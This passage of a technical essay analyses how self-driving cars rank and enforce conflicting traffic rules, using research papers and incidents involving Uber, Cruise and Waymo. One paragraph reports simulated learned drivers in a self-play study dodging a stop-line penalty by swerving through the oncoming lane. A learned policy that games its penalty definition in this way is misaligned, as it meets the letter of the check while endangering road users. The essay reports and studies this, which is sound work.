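The original rulebook compares outcomes that have already happened, but a car has to choose before it knows what others will do. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives each rule a risk measure ρ and a threshold γ. The risk measure turns the range of possible violations into one number, and the rule then counts only the excess:

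excess risk = max(ρ − γ, 0)

The risk measure can be the average violation or the worst possible one. It can also be the value at risk, which is the level that the violation will not exceed with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%. A fourth option, the conditional value at risk, is roughly the average of the violations beyond that level.

The threshold solves the problem of tiny gains on the top rule because all risks below it count as zero. Suppose the vehicle rule ranks highest in the van example, with the average as its risk measure and a threshold of 20. A 1% chance of a head-on collision scores 19.75, which counts as zero, so the car follows the pedestrian rule and swerves. At 1.1%, the score is 21.7 and the car brakes. Prediction software probably couldn't tell 1% from 1.1% in the time available, so small estimation errors could still change the decision.

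In Wongpiromsarn's own example, a car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a group of people on the pavement 25 m ahead. The example assumes a 0.1% chance that someone steps into the road whatever the car does. Slowing down at all adds a 0.9% chance, because someone may think the car is giving way, and braking harder than 3 m/s² adds another 1%. The pedestrian rule, again based on squared impact speed, ranks above lane keeping, which ranks above traffic flow and comfort.

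| Movement | Chance of hitting someone | Impact speed | Average score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 54 km/h | 0.225 | 225 |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 48 km/h | 1.75 | 175 |
| Brake to a stop | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Move 1 m sideways | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

Each of the four movements is best under some choice of risk measure and threshold, even though the ranking of the rules never changes. If the developer accepts a 0.1% chance of a collision, the car keeps going, because that breaks no other rule. If not, the car stops or moves sideways, depending on how much deviation from the lane the developer tolerates. Slowing gently is best if the developer looks only at the worst case and sets the threshold between 175 and 225. The mathematics allows this choice, but no sensible regulator would make it, because it treats hitting someone at 48 km/h as acceptable and makes a collision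 ten times as likely as if the car had kept going.

An incident in Romania inspired this example. A Tesla steered across the road to miss someone who had fallen in its path, and hit a car coming the other way. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar incident in which a scooter rider fell from the bike lane in front of a Waymo car, and the car swerved into the next lane, almost crossing into oncoming traffic. In both cases, avoiding the person took priority over keeping to the lane, but only the Tesla is reported to have hit something else.

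*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) turns these comparisons into a planning method and tests it on a simulated motorway merge. The car joins a lane between two vehicles, all travelling at about 15 m/s. Avoiding collisions ranks first, then not forcing the vehicle behind to brake hard, then keeping three-second gaps, then comfort. If the ranking is incomplete, the method first completes it, for example by merging equally ranked rules. It then works down the ranking and discards trajectories that cannot be the best.

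The first trajectory made the rear vehicle brake 0.28 m/s² harder than the threshold allowed. The method removed this excess in under a millisecond and found its final trajectory within 22 ms, under its 50 ms limit. But these times exclude the roughly 370 risk evaluations per decision, which simulate how the other drivers might respond. According to the paper, a neural network usually replaces such simulations in practice. The ranking would then depend on a learned model's risk estimates, which could be wrong in unfamiliar scenes.

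The thresholds in this test are also generous. The three-second rule allows a shortfall of up to two seconds, so a car can satisfy it with a one-second gap, which a passenger who had read only the list of rules would not expect.

### Can weights reproduce a strict order?

Ranking the rules in a strict order takes a lot of computing. The planner first minimises violations of the top rules, then minimises violations of the next group without making the first any worse, and so on. With three groups of rules and a final goal such as progress, it has to solve four problems one after another, often ten times a second. Adding all the violations into one weighted sum leaves only one problem to solve, so engineers often do this with very different weights, in the hope of getting the same answer as the strict order.

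If a trajectory can only break a rule or keep it, a ranking of rules is easy to express as weights. With four ranked rules, weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 reproduce the order, because each weight is more than the sum of the lower ones. ScenicRules uses weights of this kind to score violations. Choosing weights is harder when the size of each violation also matters.

Model-predictive control (MPC) plans a few seconds ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. In *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) worked out when a weighted sum of penalties gives exactly the same answer as a strict order of the rules. Their result depends on whether the penalty grows in proportion to the violation or to its square.

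A small example shows the difference. Suppose the speed limit is 50 km/h and the planner's performance goal is 60. With a proportional penalty, the planner chooses the speed v, at or above 50, that minimises:

(60 − v)² + w × (v − 50)

With a weight w of 10, the best speed is 55 km/h. With any weight of 20 or more, it is exactly 50, so the rule takes full priority. With a squared penalty, the planner minimises:

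(60 − v)² + w × (v − 50)²

The best speed is now 50 + 10/(1 + w). That is 51 km/h for a weight w of 9 and 50.1 km/h for a weight of 99, but no finite weight brings it down to 50. A squared penalty is close to zero for very small violations, so the planner always exceeds the limit slightly.

Even with proportional penalties, the right weights don't stay valid for long. Hajieghrary and colleagues examined one recorded drive every tenth of a second and found weights that provably reproduced the strict order at 83 of 144 usable moments. Only 9 of 82 sets of weights were still valid a tenth of a second later, and none lasted for half a second, probably because the rules limiting the car's movement kept changing. A monitor meant to detect expired weights caught 55% of cases.

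The researchers also questioned the habit of setting weights far apart, for example at 100:10:1. In nine of eleven types of driving scene, the weights they calculated for safety, legal and comfort rules were nearly equal, at about 1:1:1 or 2:1:1. In the other two, they were 168:1:1 and 1,503:1:1. One plausible explanation is that the rules rarely conflict in ordinary scenes, so each rule only has to outweigh the goal of making progress. Large differences between the weights would matter when the car has to break one rule to keep another, as in the van example.

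In simulated driving, the calculated weights did better than the habitual ones in five types of scene, worse in four and equally well in two. A version that switched to the full strict procedure whenever the monitor raised an alarm did better in nine of the eleven scene types than using that procedure all the time. The researchers treat this result as exploratory, but if it holds up, it suggests that obeying a strict order over each three-second plan doesn't guarantee the fewest serious violations over a whole drive.

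The theory also applies only to convex problems, in which any blend of two feasible trajectories is also feasible. The van example is not convex, because a blend of swerving and staying in lane would hit the pedestrian. So the theory can help fine-tune a swerve or a stop, but not choose between them.

### A controller with four tiers

*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, by largely the same group at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, uses the approach that is risky in theory. Its controller sorts nine families of rules into four tiers: safety, traffic regulations, comfort and efficiency. Slack lets the planner exceed the limits in each tier, but adds a squared penalty, with weights of 100 million, 100,000, 100 and 1 respectively. The researchers acknowledge that this favours the higher tiers but does not guarantee their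 priority. They chose squared penalties because these made the calculation more reliable.

The top weight is 1,000 times the second, but squaring the violations reduces its effect. Exceeding the road-edge limit by 1 cm adds a penalty of 100,000,000 × 0.01² = 10,000. Exceeding the speed limit by 0.32 m/s, or about 1.1 km/h, adds about the same. The controller will therefore go slightly over the road-edge limit to avoid a larger speeding violation, which a strict priority order would never allow. A trade of this size is harmless, and arguably more sensible than following a strict order.

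The researchers ran the controller in 150 simulated scenes based on Waymo recordings. It took a median of 28 ms to plan. Without a time limit, the slowest calculation took 5.7 s, too slow for an emergency. With a limit of 90 ms, the slowest took 104 ms, and in about 12% of cases the car used the best plan found by then.

The controller complied with 16 safety and traffic rules 93.6% of the time, compared with 93.7% for a replay of the human drivers and about 91.5% for two simpler planners. When the researchers gave all four tiers of rules the same weight, the controller fell short of the human drivers by 0.91 percentage points instead of 0.04. When they raised all the weights to 100 million, the gap was 1.03 points. The ranking itself therefore seems to help, not just the size of the penalties, although the differences are small.

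The near-tie with human drivers is less impressive because the average gives no extra weight to high-priority rules. The car's compliance was 2.9 points lower than the human drivers' on avoiding non-traversable surfaces and 2.1 points lower on the drivable-area rule, but 2.6 points higher on following distance. These differences cancel out in the average, even though the controller ranks the road boundary in the top tier and following distance in the bottom one. A test of a priority system should therefore report each tier separately.

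### Do people agree with the ranking?

Chang and colleagues compared a rulebook with human judgements. ScenicRules has 19 rules, which could be arranged in more than 10³⁵ ways. To keep the number of arrangements manageable, the researchers sort the rules into groups, such as avoiding collisions, staying on the correct side of the road, keeping clearance, and behaving predictably. Users rank the groups instead of the individual rules.

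One test used an existing dataset of 92 driving scenes in which people had said which of two trajectories they preferred. A single ranking of the rules, chosen without looking at the data, agreed with the majority preference in 80.9% of comparisons. That is close to the limit for any ranking, because a typical individual agreed with the majority only about 84% of the time. A model trained on the preferences did only slightly better, at 82.3%, and is much harder to inspect.

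Agreement rose from 81% to 86% when the researchers kept collision avoidance on top but let the order of the other groups vary from scene to scene. This supports the view that priorities depend on the situation. However, the researchers chose each scene's order to fit the judgements about that scene, so the 86% measures how well the rankings can fit known preferences, not how well they would predict preferences in a new scene.

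In one scene, several pedestrians walked close to the car. The standard ranking favoured a lane change to give them more room, but most people wanted the car to stay on course. Their preferred order for this scene put predictability above clearance, apparently because the pedestrians had caused the problem by approaching the car. The scene involved discomfort rather than an imminent collision, so we can infer little from it about what people would want in the van example.

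How a rule measures violations can matter as much as its rank. Normally, the rule about the correct side of the road applies to the whole car. When the researchers changed it to check only the car's centre, the rulebook's preference changed in 69 comparisons, and a different rule decided the result in 171 comparisons. In the van example, a swerve that kept the car's centre on its own side would not break the changed rule.

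Chang and colleagues also used their benchmark to search for scenes in which two simulated drivers, one rule-based and one learned, would fail. In each group of scenes, between 77% and 99% of the samples broke at least one rule. These are not normal driving rates, because the search looked for failures. But when so many samples fail, a pass-or-fail test is of little use for comparing drivers, and it helps to know which rules each one broke and how badly.

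### Testing language models on conflicting rules

*DriveCombo* tests whether multimodal models, which process both images and text, can resolve conflicts between traffic rules. It contains about 70,000 multiple-choice questions based on driving manuals and traffic codes from five countries. The questions have five levels of difficulty, from questions about a single rule to questions about conflicting rules. In the benchmark, two rules conflict if one requires a type of action that the other forbids. A language model checks whether both rules could apply in the same place at the same time, and people review doubtful cases.

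The researchers tested 14 models, and accuracy fell as the questions became harder, most of all when rules conflicted. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the scores apply to 2025 models, not those of late 2026. Training a driving model on the benchmark also brought its planned paths 17.3% closer to the recorded ones. That is useful, but it measures how closely the model matches a human driver, who may have broken a rule.

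The researchers derive one correct answer to each question from a fixed principle about which duties take priority. Thirty human drivers answered more than 98% of a sample of questions correctly. The researchers take this as evidence that the benchmark is reliable. The result does show that the questions are clear, but it also suggests that they mostly cover conflicts with a well-known answer, such as whether to make way for an ambulance. People disagree much more when they compare actual trajectories, as they did in the preference data that Chang and colleagues used.

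A fixed ranking of duties also leaves out the quantities that decide the van example. "Avoiding a pedestrian comes before staying behind the line" is a good answer if the other lane is empty and a terrible one if a lorry is 50 m away. *DriveCombo* might not even count the van example as a conflict, because the two rules concern different actions, hitting a person and crossing a line. A high score would show that a model can rank traffic duties in the conventional order, but not that it can weigh a certain impact at 34 km/h against a small chance of one at 160 km/h.

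### Who should set the order?

Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulations, rather than engineers, should set the most important priorities, which concern safety and liability. They want an informed public debate first and would leave the details to manufacturers. They would put human safety at the top and consider almost everything else open to discussion. Their cars used about 15 rules in 2019, and they estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

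This division of labour is sensible, and rulebooks suit it well because companies can add priorities without reversing the regulator's. But a regulator that set only the order of priority would leave much undecided. In Wongpiromsarn's example, the same order allows the car to keep going, slow down, stop or move sideways. To control the outcome, the regulator would also have to say how to measure each violation, how to deal with uncertainty and how much risk is acceptable. Setting that level of risk is much harder than agreeing that collisions matter more than lane markings, because the regulator would have to publish an acceptable probability of hitting someone.

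A single order of priority is also unlikely to suit every situation. Chang and colleagues suggest that an ambulance on duty may put progress above road rules, that a car in dense traffic should give more weight to being predictable, and that a car with weak brakes should keep larger distances. These are reasonable exceptions, but the car must recognise which situation it is in. If it changes its priorities halfway through a manoeuvre because traffic has become denser, it could abandon a swerve that was safe only if completed.

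The alternative is to keep one ranking and write the circumstances into the rules. Chang and colleagues suggest that, in the scene with the approaching pedestrians, the clearance rule could distinguish violations the car causes from those others cause. The car would then stay on course without changing the ranking. However, its software would have to judge, while the pedestrians were still moving, who was responsible for the lack of space.

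## When does enforcing a safety rule make things worse?

Ranking the rules determines which one takes priority, but it does not help if a rule responds to a hazard that isn't there. A checker can brake hard for a plastic sheet, and a fallback can do more harm than the movement it replaced. Developers can reduce false alarms by making the checker slower or less sensitive, but this also reduces protection against real hazards.

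### How false alarms come to outnumber real hazards

Suppose a checker makes ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour, and wrongly rejects a safe trajectory once in a million decisions. It will then intervene needlessly once every 1,000,000 / 36,000 = 27.8 hours. If a hazard that requires the checker occurs once in 10,000 hours of driving, there will be 360 needless interventions for every necessary one. The error rate would have to fall to one in 360 million decisions for the two to be equally common.

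Some needless interventions are harmless. If each needed one prevents a crash, the checker prevents more crashes than it causes as long as fewer than one in 360 needless interventions leads to a crash. Brief stops on a quiet street would easily stay below that rate, but emergency braking in dense motorway traffic might not.

The engineers who tune the checker mostly see it intervene when it shouldn't. With a test fleet of ten cars that each drive ten hours a day, they would have three or four needless interventions to explain every day, but would see a real hazard only about once in 100 days. If they loosen the checker, complaints about these interventions stop within days, but it may be months before the checker misses a real hazard as a result.

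Designers can raise the checker's threshold for intervening, or they can make it wait. Waiting helps because many false alarms last only a moment. Suppose each false alarm has an even chance of disappearing at each decision. If the checker waits for ten decisions, or one second, only one false alarm in 1,024 lasts that long, and needless interventions fall to about one every 28,000 hours. Real hazards then outnumber needless interventions by nearly three to one. Waiting helps much less with persistent errors, such as a shadow that the software keeps mistaking for an object. If each false alarm has a 90% chance of lasting until the next decision, 35% of them last the full second.

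The car also waits when the hazard is real. In the van example, waiting one more second raises the speed at which the car hits the pedestrian from 34 to 76 km/h. As a compromise, the car could brake gently at 3 m/s² during that second and fully afterwards, which would lower the impact speed to 62 km/h. A false alarm would then cause only a mild slowdown, but the car would still hit a real pedestrian much faster than if it had braked fully at once.

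### Uber's one-second wait

Uber's test cars used a delay of this kind. On 18 March 2018, one killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's own automated driving system, with a human operator at the wheel. The fullest account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US.

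The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 s before impact, when the car was travelling at 71 km/h. The software classed her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the class changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane. Uber had also not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software did not detect that she was in the car's path until 1.2 s before impact.

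The Uber self-driving car that hit a woman at 63 km/h had software that restricted emergency braking. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second while it verified the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told investigators that it added this delay because it was concerned about false alarms. After that second, the software braked hard only if the maximum braking it was allowed to use could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. The car therefore braked less when it could no longer avoid a collision.

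A rough calculation shows how much the policy affected the impact speed. The car covered about 22 m in the last 1.2 s, and police found that it could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. With the same 0.3 s delay as in the van example, full braking would have reduced the impact speed to about 31 km/h. Removing only the one-second wait would have reduced it much less, because under the jerk limit the braking took 1.4 s to reach 7 m/s².

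The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but the car was set up to deactivate it whenever Uber's system was driving. According to Volvo and Uber, this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not assign priority if both systems sent it braking commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so the real figures would probably be somewhat worse.

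For more than four seconds before the crash, the software did not brake because it had misjudged where the woman was going. When it did detect the danger, Uber's design suppressed the safety rule that called for braking.

Uber had some reason to worry about needless braking. In the 18 months before the crash, its cars were in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not attribute those collisions to false alarms. It accepted that a brief pause before braking may be reasonable in an experimental system, but found that not braking when it could only make a crash less severe had increased the risk. Uber's main safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone. The software did not alert the operator when the one-second pause began.

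After the crash, Uber allowed maximum braking to reduce the severity of a collision, kept Volvo's emergency braking active, and stopped discarding an object's history when its class changed. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. That figure is Uber's own reconstruction, but it suggests that better perception would have helped most, because ordinary braking would have been enough at that distance, about 80 m.

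### Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was pinned underneath, dragging her 20 feet, or 6 m (Fortune, 2024). She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the cause. IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* summarises Exponent's findings. The car correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other vehicle before the first collision. The software then wrongly classified the car's own collision with her as a side impact, so it directed the car to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists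 three underlying errors: the software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position.

Pulling over after a minor side impact is sensible, because a car that stays in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Here, a perception error triggered that rule in the wrong situation. When Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles, it similarly told NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, that its collision detection subsystem could make a car try to pull over when it should stay still. None of these accounts describes a conflict between a learned planner and a safety rule, so there are no grounds for calling the dragging an arbitration failure.

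The case shows why a fallback needs its own check. Leaving it unchecked, as Mosaic does, is defensible for an emergency stop, but a pull-over moves the car, so it is safe only if nobody is underneath or directly beside it. If the sensors cannot see under the car, detecting nobody there is very weak evidence that the space is clear.

One of the two possible mistakes is also much worse than the other. Suppose moving with a person under the car is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes. The car should then move only if it estimates at least a 99.9% probability that nobody is there. Its estimate will seldom be that high after a collision whose cause it can't identify.

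A Waymo car behaved differently in January 2026, after it hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. It had been travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). The NTSB found that it braked to a stop in its lane almost immediately. A remote worker called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. This was an easier case than Cruise's, because the child had got up and walked to the side of the road, but the car correctly stayed still until a person had assessed the situation.

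### How a courtesy rule released cars from a school bus

The clearest real case of one rule overriding another involves school buses. In the US, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for such a bus but set off again too early.

Waymo explained the cause in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had features that kept the car from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While the car was waiting, the software sometimes determined that it might be in the way of the school bus or another priority vehicle, and moved it. Staying stopped and keeping out of the way are both reasonable requirements, but the software put keeping out of the way first when the car should have stayed stopped.

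These features had existed for some time without causing this problem. It appeared after an August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. With the new predictions, the software began to classify the car as obstructing the bus, which activated a bad priority in another component.

This kind of fault is hard to find by testing the updated component alone. A catalogue of 25 rules contains 300 pairs, and a change in prediction can make any pair conflict in scenes where it didn't before. Developers would need to retest the rule priorities after every update to perception or prediction, even if the rules stayed the same.

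Waymo linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to the behaviour. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and the new software prioritised staying stopped over clearing the way. The update may not have solved the wider problem. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether it had failed, because most of the reported violations happened after Waymo deployed it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The later violations may not share the same cause, and a person made the mistake in at least one of them.

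### Closed lanes and police directions

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the Phoenix entries to a failure to recognise the signs, which is a perception error. It said that in the Bay Area the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

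Giving priority to the wrong hazard is, broadly, an arbitration error, but Waymo did not specify which cause applied to which car. Such an error could arise because a closed lane usually has no traffic, so a planner that rewards distance from other vehicles would score it highly. The danger comes from workers and machinery further along, possibly beyond sensor range. A rule about cones protects people the car may not yet have detected, so a planner that weighs only visible hazards will undervalue the rule.

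In June, Waymo updated its software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when the car might be in one. Waymo returned to freeways on 25 June, but its cars kept entering closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November.

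California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) names two incidents behind the decision. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US 101. The next day, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. It stopped freeway driving in its other markets and filed another recall, covering 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November, its only remedy was keeping the cars off freeways. Waymo has not published a detailed cause for the autumn incidents, so it is not yet clear whether the cars' perception or their priorities were at fault.

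The highway patrol incident raises a different problem. When police hold back traffic, the road ahead may be empty and the lane markings may permit overtaking, so the police vehicles are the only sign that drivers should stay behind. Hogan notes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police sometimes need drivers to ignore the normally posted laws and follow an officer's instructions. A checker that enforces traffic lights and lane markings but cannot recognise police directions will sometimes block the correct movement and sometimes permit a wrong one.

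Police directions should therefore rank above signals and lane markings but below the rules against hitting people. If an officer waves a car through a red light, the car should go, but it should still stop for anyone on the crossing.

The software also needs a rule for how long a direction lasts. Waymo's other November recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. If a direction expires when the officer is out of view, a passing lorry can cancel it, but if it never expires, the car may keep waiting after the officer has left. Uber's software had a similar weakness when it discarded the woman's earlier positions, because in both cases the safe response depends on information the sensors no longer show. A sensible default is to keep a "stop" direction in force until the officer or another clear signal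 replaces it, and to ask for help if that takes too long.

### Stopping is not always safe

Stopped cars can become a hazard. During a power cut on 20 December 2025, traffic lights went dark across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped and blocked streets.

Waymo (2025) explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. This rule was correct, and so was the cars' perception that the lights were off. But a car sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was making the safest choice. The power cut produced so many of these requests at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

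Confirmation requests can back up quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. They can easily handle the five requests a minute that arrive on a normal day. If a power cut raises that to 30, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach the front. The confirmation check may have been a sensible precaution for a single car, but it failed because a common cause made many cars need it at the same time, just as fog can disable two detectors at once.

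Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks. Without a connection, cars that wait for an answer over a radio link can't get one, however many people are on duty. Axios suggests that hundreds of robotaxis could freeze after an earthquake, flood or fire. Philip Koopman, who earlier criticised the assumptions behind RSS, argued in a news report carried by LexisNexis that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. That seems reasonable, because a disaster would combine dark traffic signals, blocked roads and lost connections while fire engines need the same streets.

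Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park, and later issued an update that gives the cars more information about regional power cuts, according to Smart Cities Dive. Where a car stops matters as much as the decision to stop. One car stopped at a junction is a nuisance, but 50 can close a district. A checker that judges each car separately cannot detect this problem, because each stop looks harmless on its own. The company has to set a fleet-wide limit, such as a maximum number of cars waiting in traffic lanes in one area, and direct the rest to park before they need help.

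Stopping can also be dangerous for a single car. A car that has entered a freeway construction zone by mistake may stop in the path of a lorry or a work crew, but driving on at speed endangers the same people. Waymo's June update made the car slow down and let remote workers help more.

### What remote workers can and cannot do

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the car information or advice, but the car still does the driving. The car may send the person a question, such as whether a lane is closed, or the person may suggest a path. This makes good use of human judgement when the car has stopped safely and the scene is unusual.

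Remote help would come too late in the van example, where the pedestrian is 1.4 s away, because sending the video, getting a person's attention and receiving an answer would take longer than that. It therefore can't replace a checker or an emergency fallback.

People also make mistakes. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, that stopped on 12 January 2026 for a school bus with its lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the error was hardly unusual, but the car had been doing the right thing until it received the answer.

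Even if remote workers are usually right, a "No" from one of them can leave a substantial chance that the signals are active. Suppose the software estimates an 80% chance that the signals are active, and remote workers answer this type of question wrongly 2% of the time. The probability of a wrong "No" is then 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016, and the probability of a correct "No" is 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.196. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.196) = 7.5%, which is far too high for driving past children.

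A safer design would let a remote worker freely make the car more cautious but require more checks to make it less cautious. To release a car from a school-bus stop, for example, the software could require a "No" from the worker plus either a low estimate from the car's own cameras or agreement from a second worker. This would cause more delays and need more staff, who can be scarce when many cars need help, as they were during the power cut.

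School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about companies' use of remote workers. California's 2026 rules require companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Officials can also order a company's cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. These limits would help a fire crew clear a street if the cars still have a connection.

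### The case for keeping a strict veto

Most of these incidents involve a rule that gave way too easily, so they are not a strong argument for making rules more flexible. Uber delayed emergency braking. Waymo's software let a courtesy rule override a school-bus stop, and may have let other freeway hazards outrank a closed lane. In another recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo disclosed that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop when they detected a flooded lane they possibly could not cross. A strict veto on entering such a lane would have prevented that.

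Even the Cruise case is compatible with a strict veto. The harm came from a command to move, and a rule against any movement after an unexplained collision would have kept the car still. Only the power cut clearly involved too much caution, and the main problem there was a shortage of people to answer questions.

These cases show that weak enforcement can be dangerous, but they can't be used to estimate how often strict enforcement causes harm. Recalls and crash investigations cover cars that broke a rule or hurt someone, while thousands of needless stops may leave no public record. In simulation, where researchers count both kinds of failure, strict safety layers often reduced collisions but left more routes unfinished.

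A stronger argument for a strict veto is that engineers can test it. Every exception depends on the software recognising when it applies, and exceptions combine. Ten exceptions that may each apply or not give 1,024 combinations, most of which will never occur in test drives. A strict veto also means that engineers have to fix the perception errors that cause false alarms, because nobody may suppress the emergency brake to make rides smoother.

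This argument works best where standing still is nearly always acceptable and the sensors are reliable, as with a stopped school bus or a flooded road. It works badly for the solid line in the van example, because a strict veto would forbid the swerve even if the other lane were empty for a kilometre. Developers should therefore reserve strict vetoes for rules that directly protect people, and write exceptions to rules about markings and signals, including one for when police are directing traffic.

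## Can the rules be trained into the learned driver instead?

A checker matters only when the learned policy proposes something the rules forbid. If training could teach the policy to follow the rules, and to depart from them when it should, the policy and the checker would not conflict. The false alarms and stuck cars that checkers cause would also disappear.

### The case for a single learned driver

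People cannot write down everything a good driver knows. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's work on AI software, argued in 2025 that human values are easier to learn from data than to put into code. In one of his examples, a car meets a large puddle and can either drive through it or move into the oncoming lane, which is normally a bad idea but reasonable if the road ahead is visibly clear. A programmer would have to specify how large the puddle must be and how far the car must be able to see, whereas a model trained on enough driving can learn the trade-off. Wayve, a British company that supplies driving software to carmakers, also favours a single learned model over hand-written rules and detailed maps.

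A company could accept these arguments and still keep a few hard limits around the model, so we can't tell from them which explicit checks Tesla and Wayve keep in 2026.

Obeying the law can also be dangerous if it surprises people. PlusAI (2026), a self-driving truck developer, warns that "lawful but unnatural" driving can confuse nearby drivers, and gives the example of a cautious driver who gets hit from behind. A checker can test whether a movement is lawful much more easily than whether other drivers will expect it.

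Even Waymo, which calls its validation layer "non-negotiable", accepts part of this argument. It now prefers a few large models to many specialised ones, because the data then determines what is relevant "rather than brittle human priors".

The case against an outside veto also gets stronger as the learned driver improves. Suppose a policy makes 100 dangerous proposals in a million decisions. A checker catches 90 of them and wrongly rejects 50 safe proposals, so 64% of its interventions are useful. If better training reduces dangerous proposals to one in a million, the same checker catches 0.9 on average and still rejects 50 safe ones. Fewer than 2% of its interventions are useful, so even slightly harmful false alarms could outweigh the benefit.

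This is a good argument, but it requires the developer to know that the policy has become that reliable. The rate of an error that occurs once in a million decisions is hard to measure, especially if the error happens mainly in situations the tests leave out.

### What a penalty teaches

The simplest way to train a rule into a policy is to deduct a penalty from its reward for each violation. The policy then does better by breaking the rule whenever the gain exceeds the penalty. Suppose the policy loses 0.01 of reward for each second it waits and 1 for running a red light. At an empty junction, it does better by waiting if it expects the light to change within 100 seconds, and by driving through if it expects a longer wait. Driving through may be sensible if the light is broken, but the policy would do the same at a working light that stays red for two minutes.

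Raising a penalty does not always improve behaviour. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, the study of simulated cars in Tartu, each car had its own penalty for hitting the edge of the road. Cars with very low penalties hit the edge more often, but above a quarter of the maximum, a higher penalty made no further difference.

The definition of a violation matters at least as much as the size of the penalty. The Tartu simulator penalised a car for touching a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane that led into the junction. Some cars avoided the penalty by driving around the line through the oncoming lane. The researchers inspected 110 red-light violations and attributed about 16% to this manoeuvre. Most of the others arose because training and testing defined a violation differently. A car that had crossed the line before the light turned red was not penalised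 in training, but it was penalised in testing if it had not yet fully entered the junction.

The researchers suggest an extra penalty for driving through a junction on red. They cannot yet write a penalty for failing to yield at a stop line, because they have not found a general way to determine whether a car has yielded. A checker for the same rule would also need a way to determine this.

Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the fixed price with a limit. The developer chooses an acceptable average cost d, such as the number of red-light violations per trip, and training looks for the policy that achieves:

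highest average reward, subject to average cost ≤ d

A common method is to train the policy to maximise reward − λ × (violation rate − d), where d is the highest violation rate allowed. Training raises λ when the policy exceeds this limit and lowers λ when the policy is well within it, so engineers don't have to guess the right value. But the limit applies to the average across all trips. If d is one violation per 10,000 trips, and one trip in 10,000 passes a junction with an unusual layout, the policy could run a red light there every time and still comply.

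### GIGAFLOW's 1.6 billion kilometres

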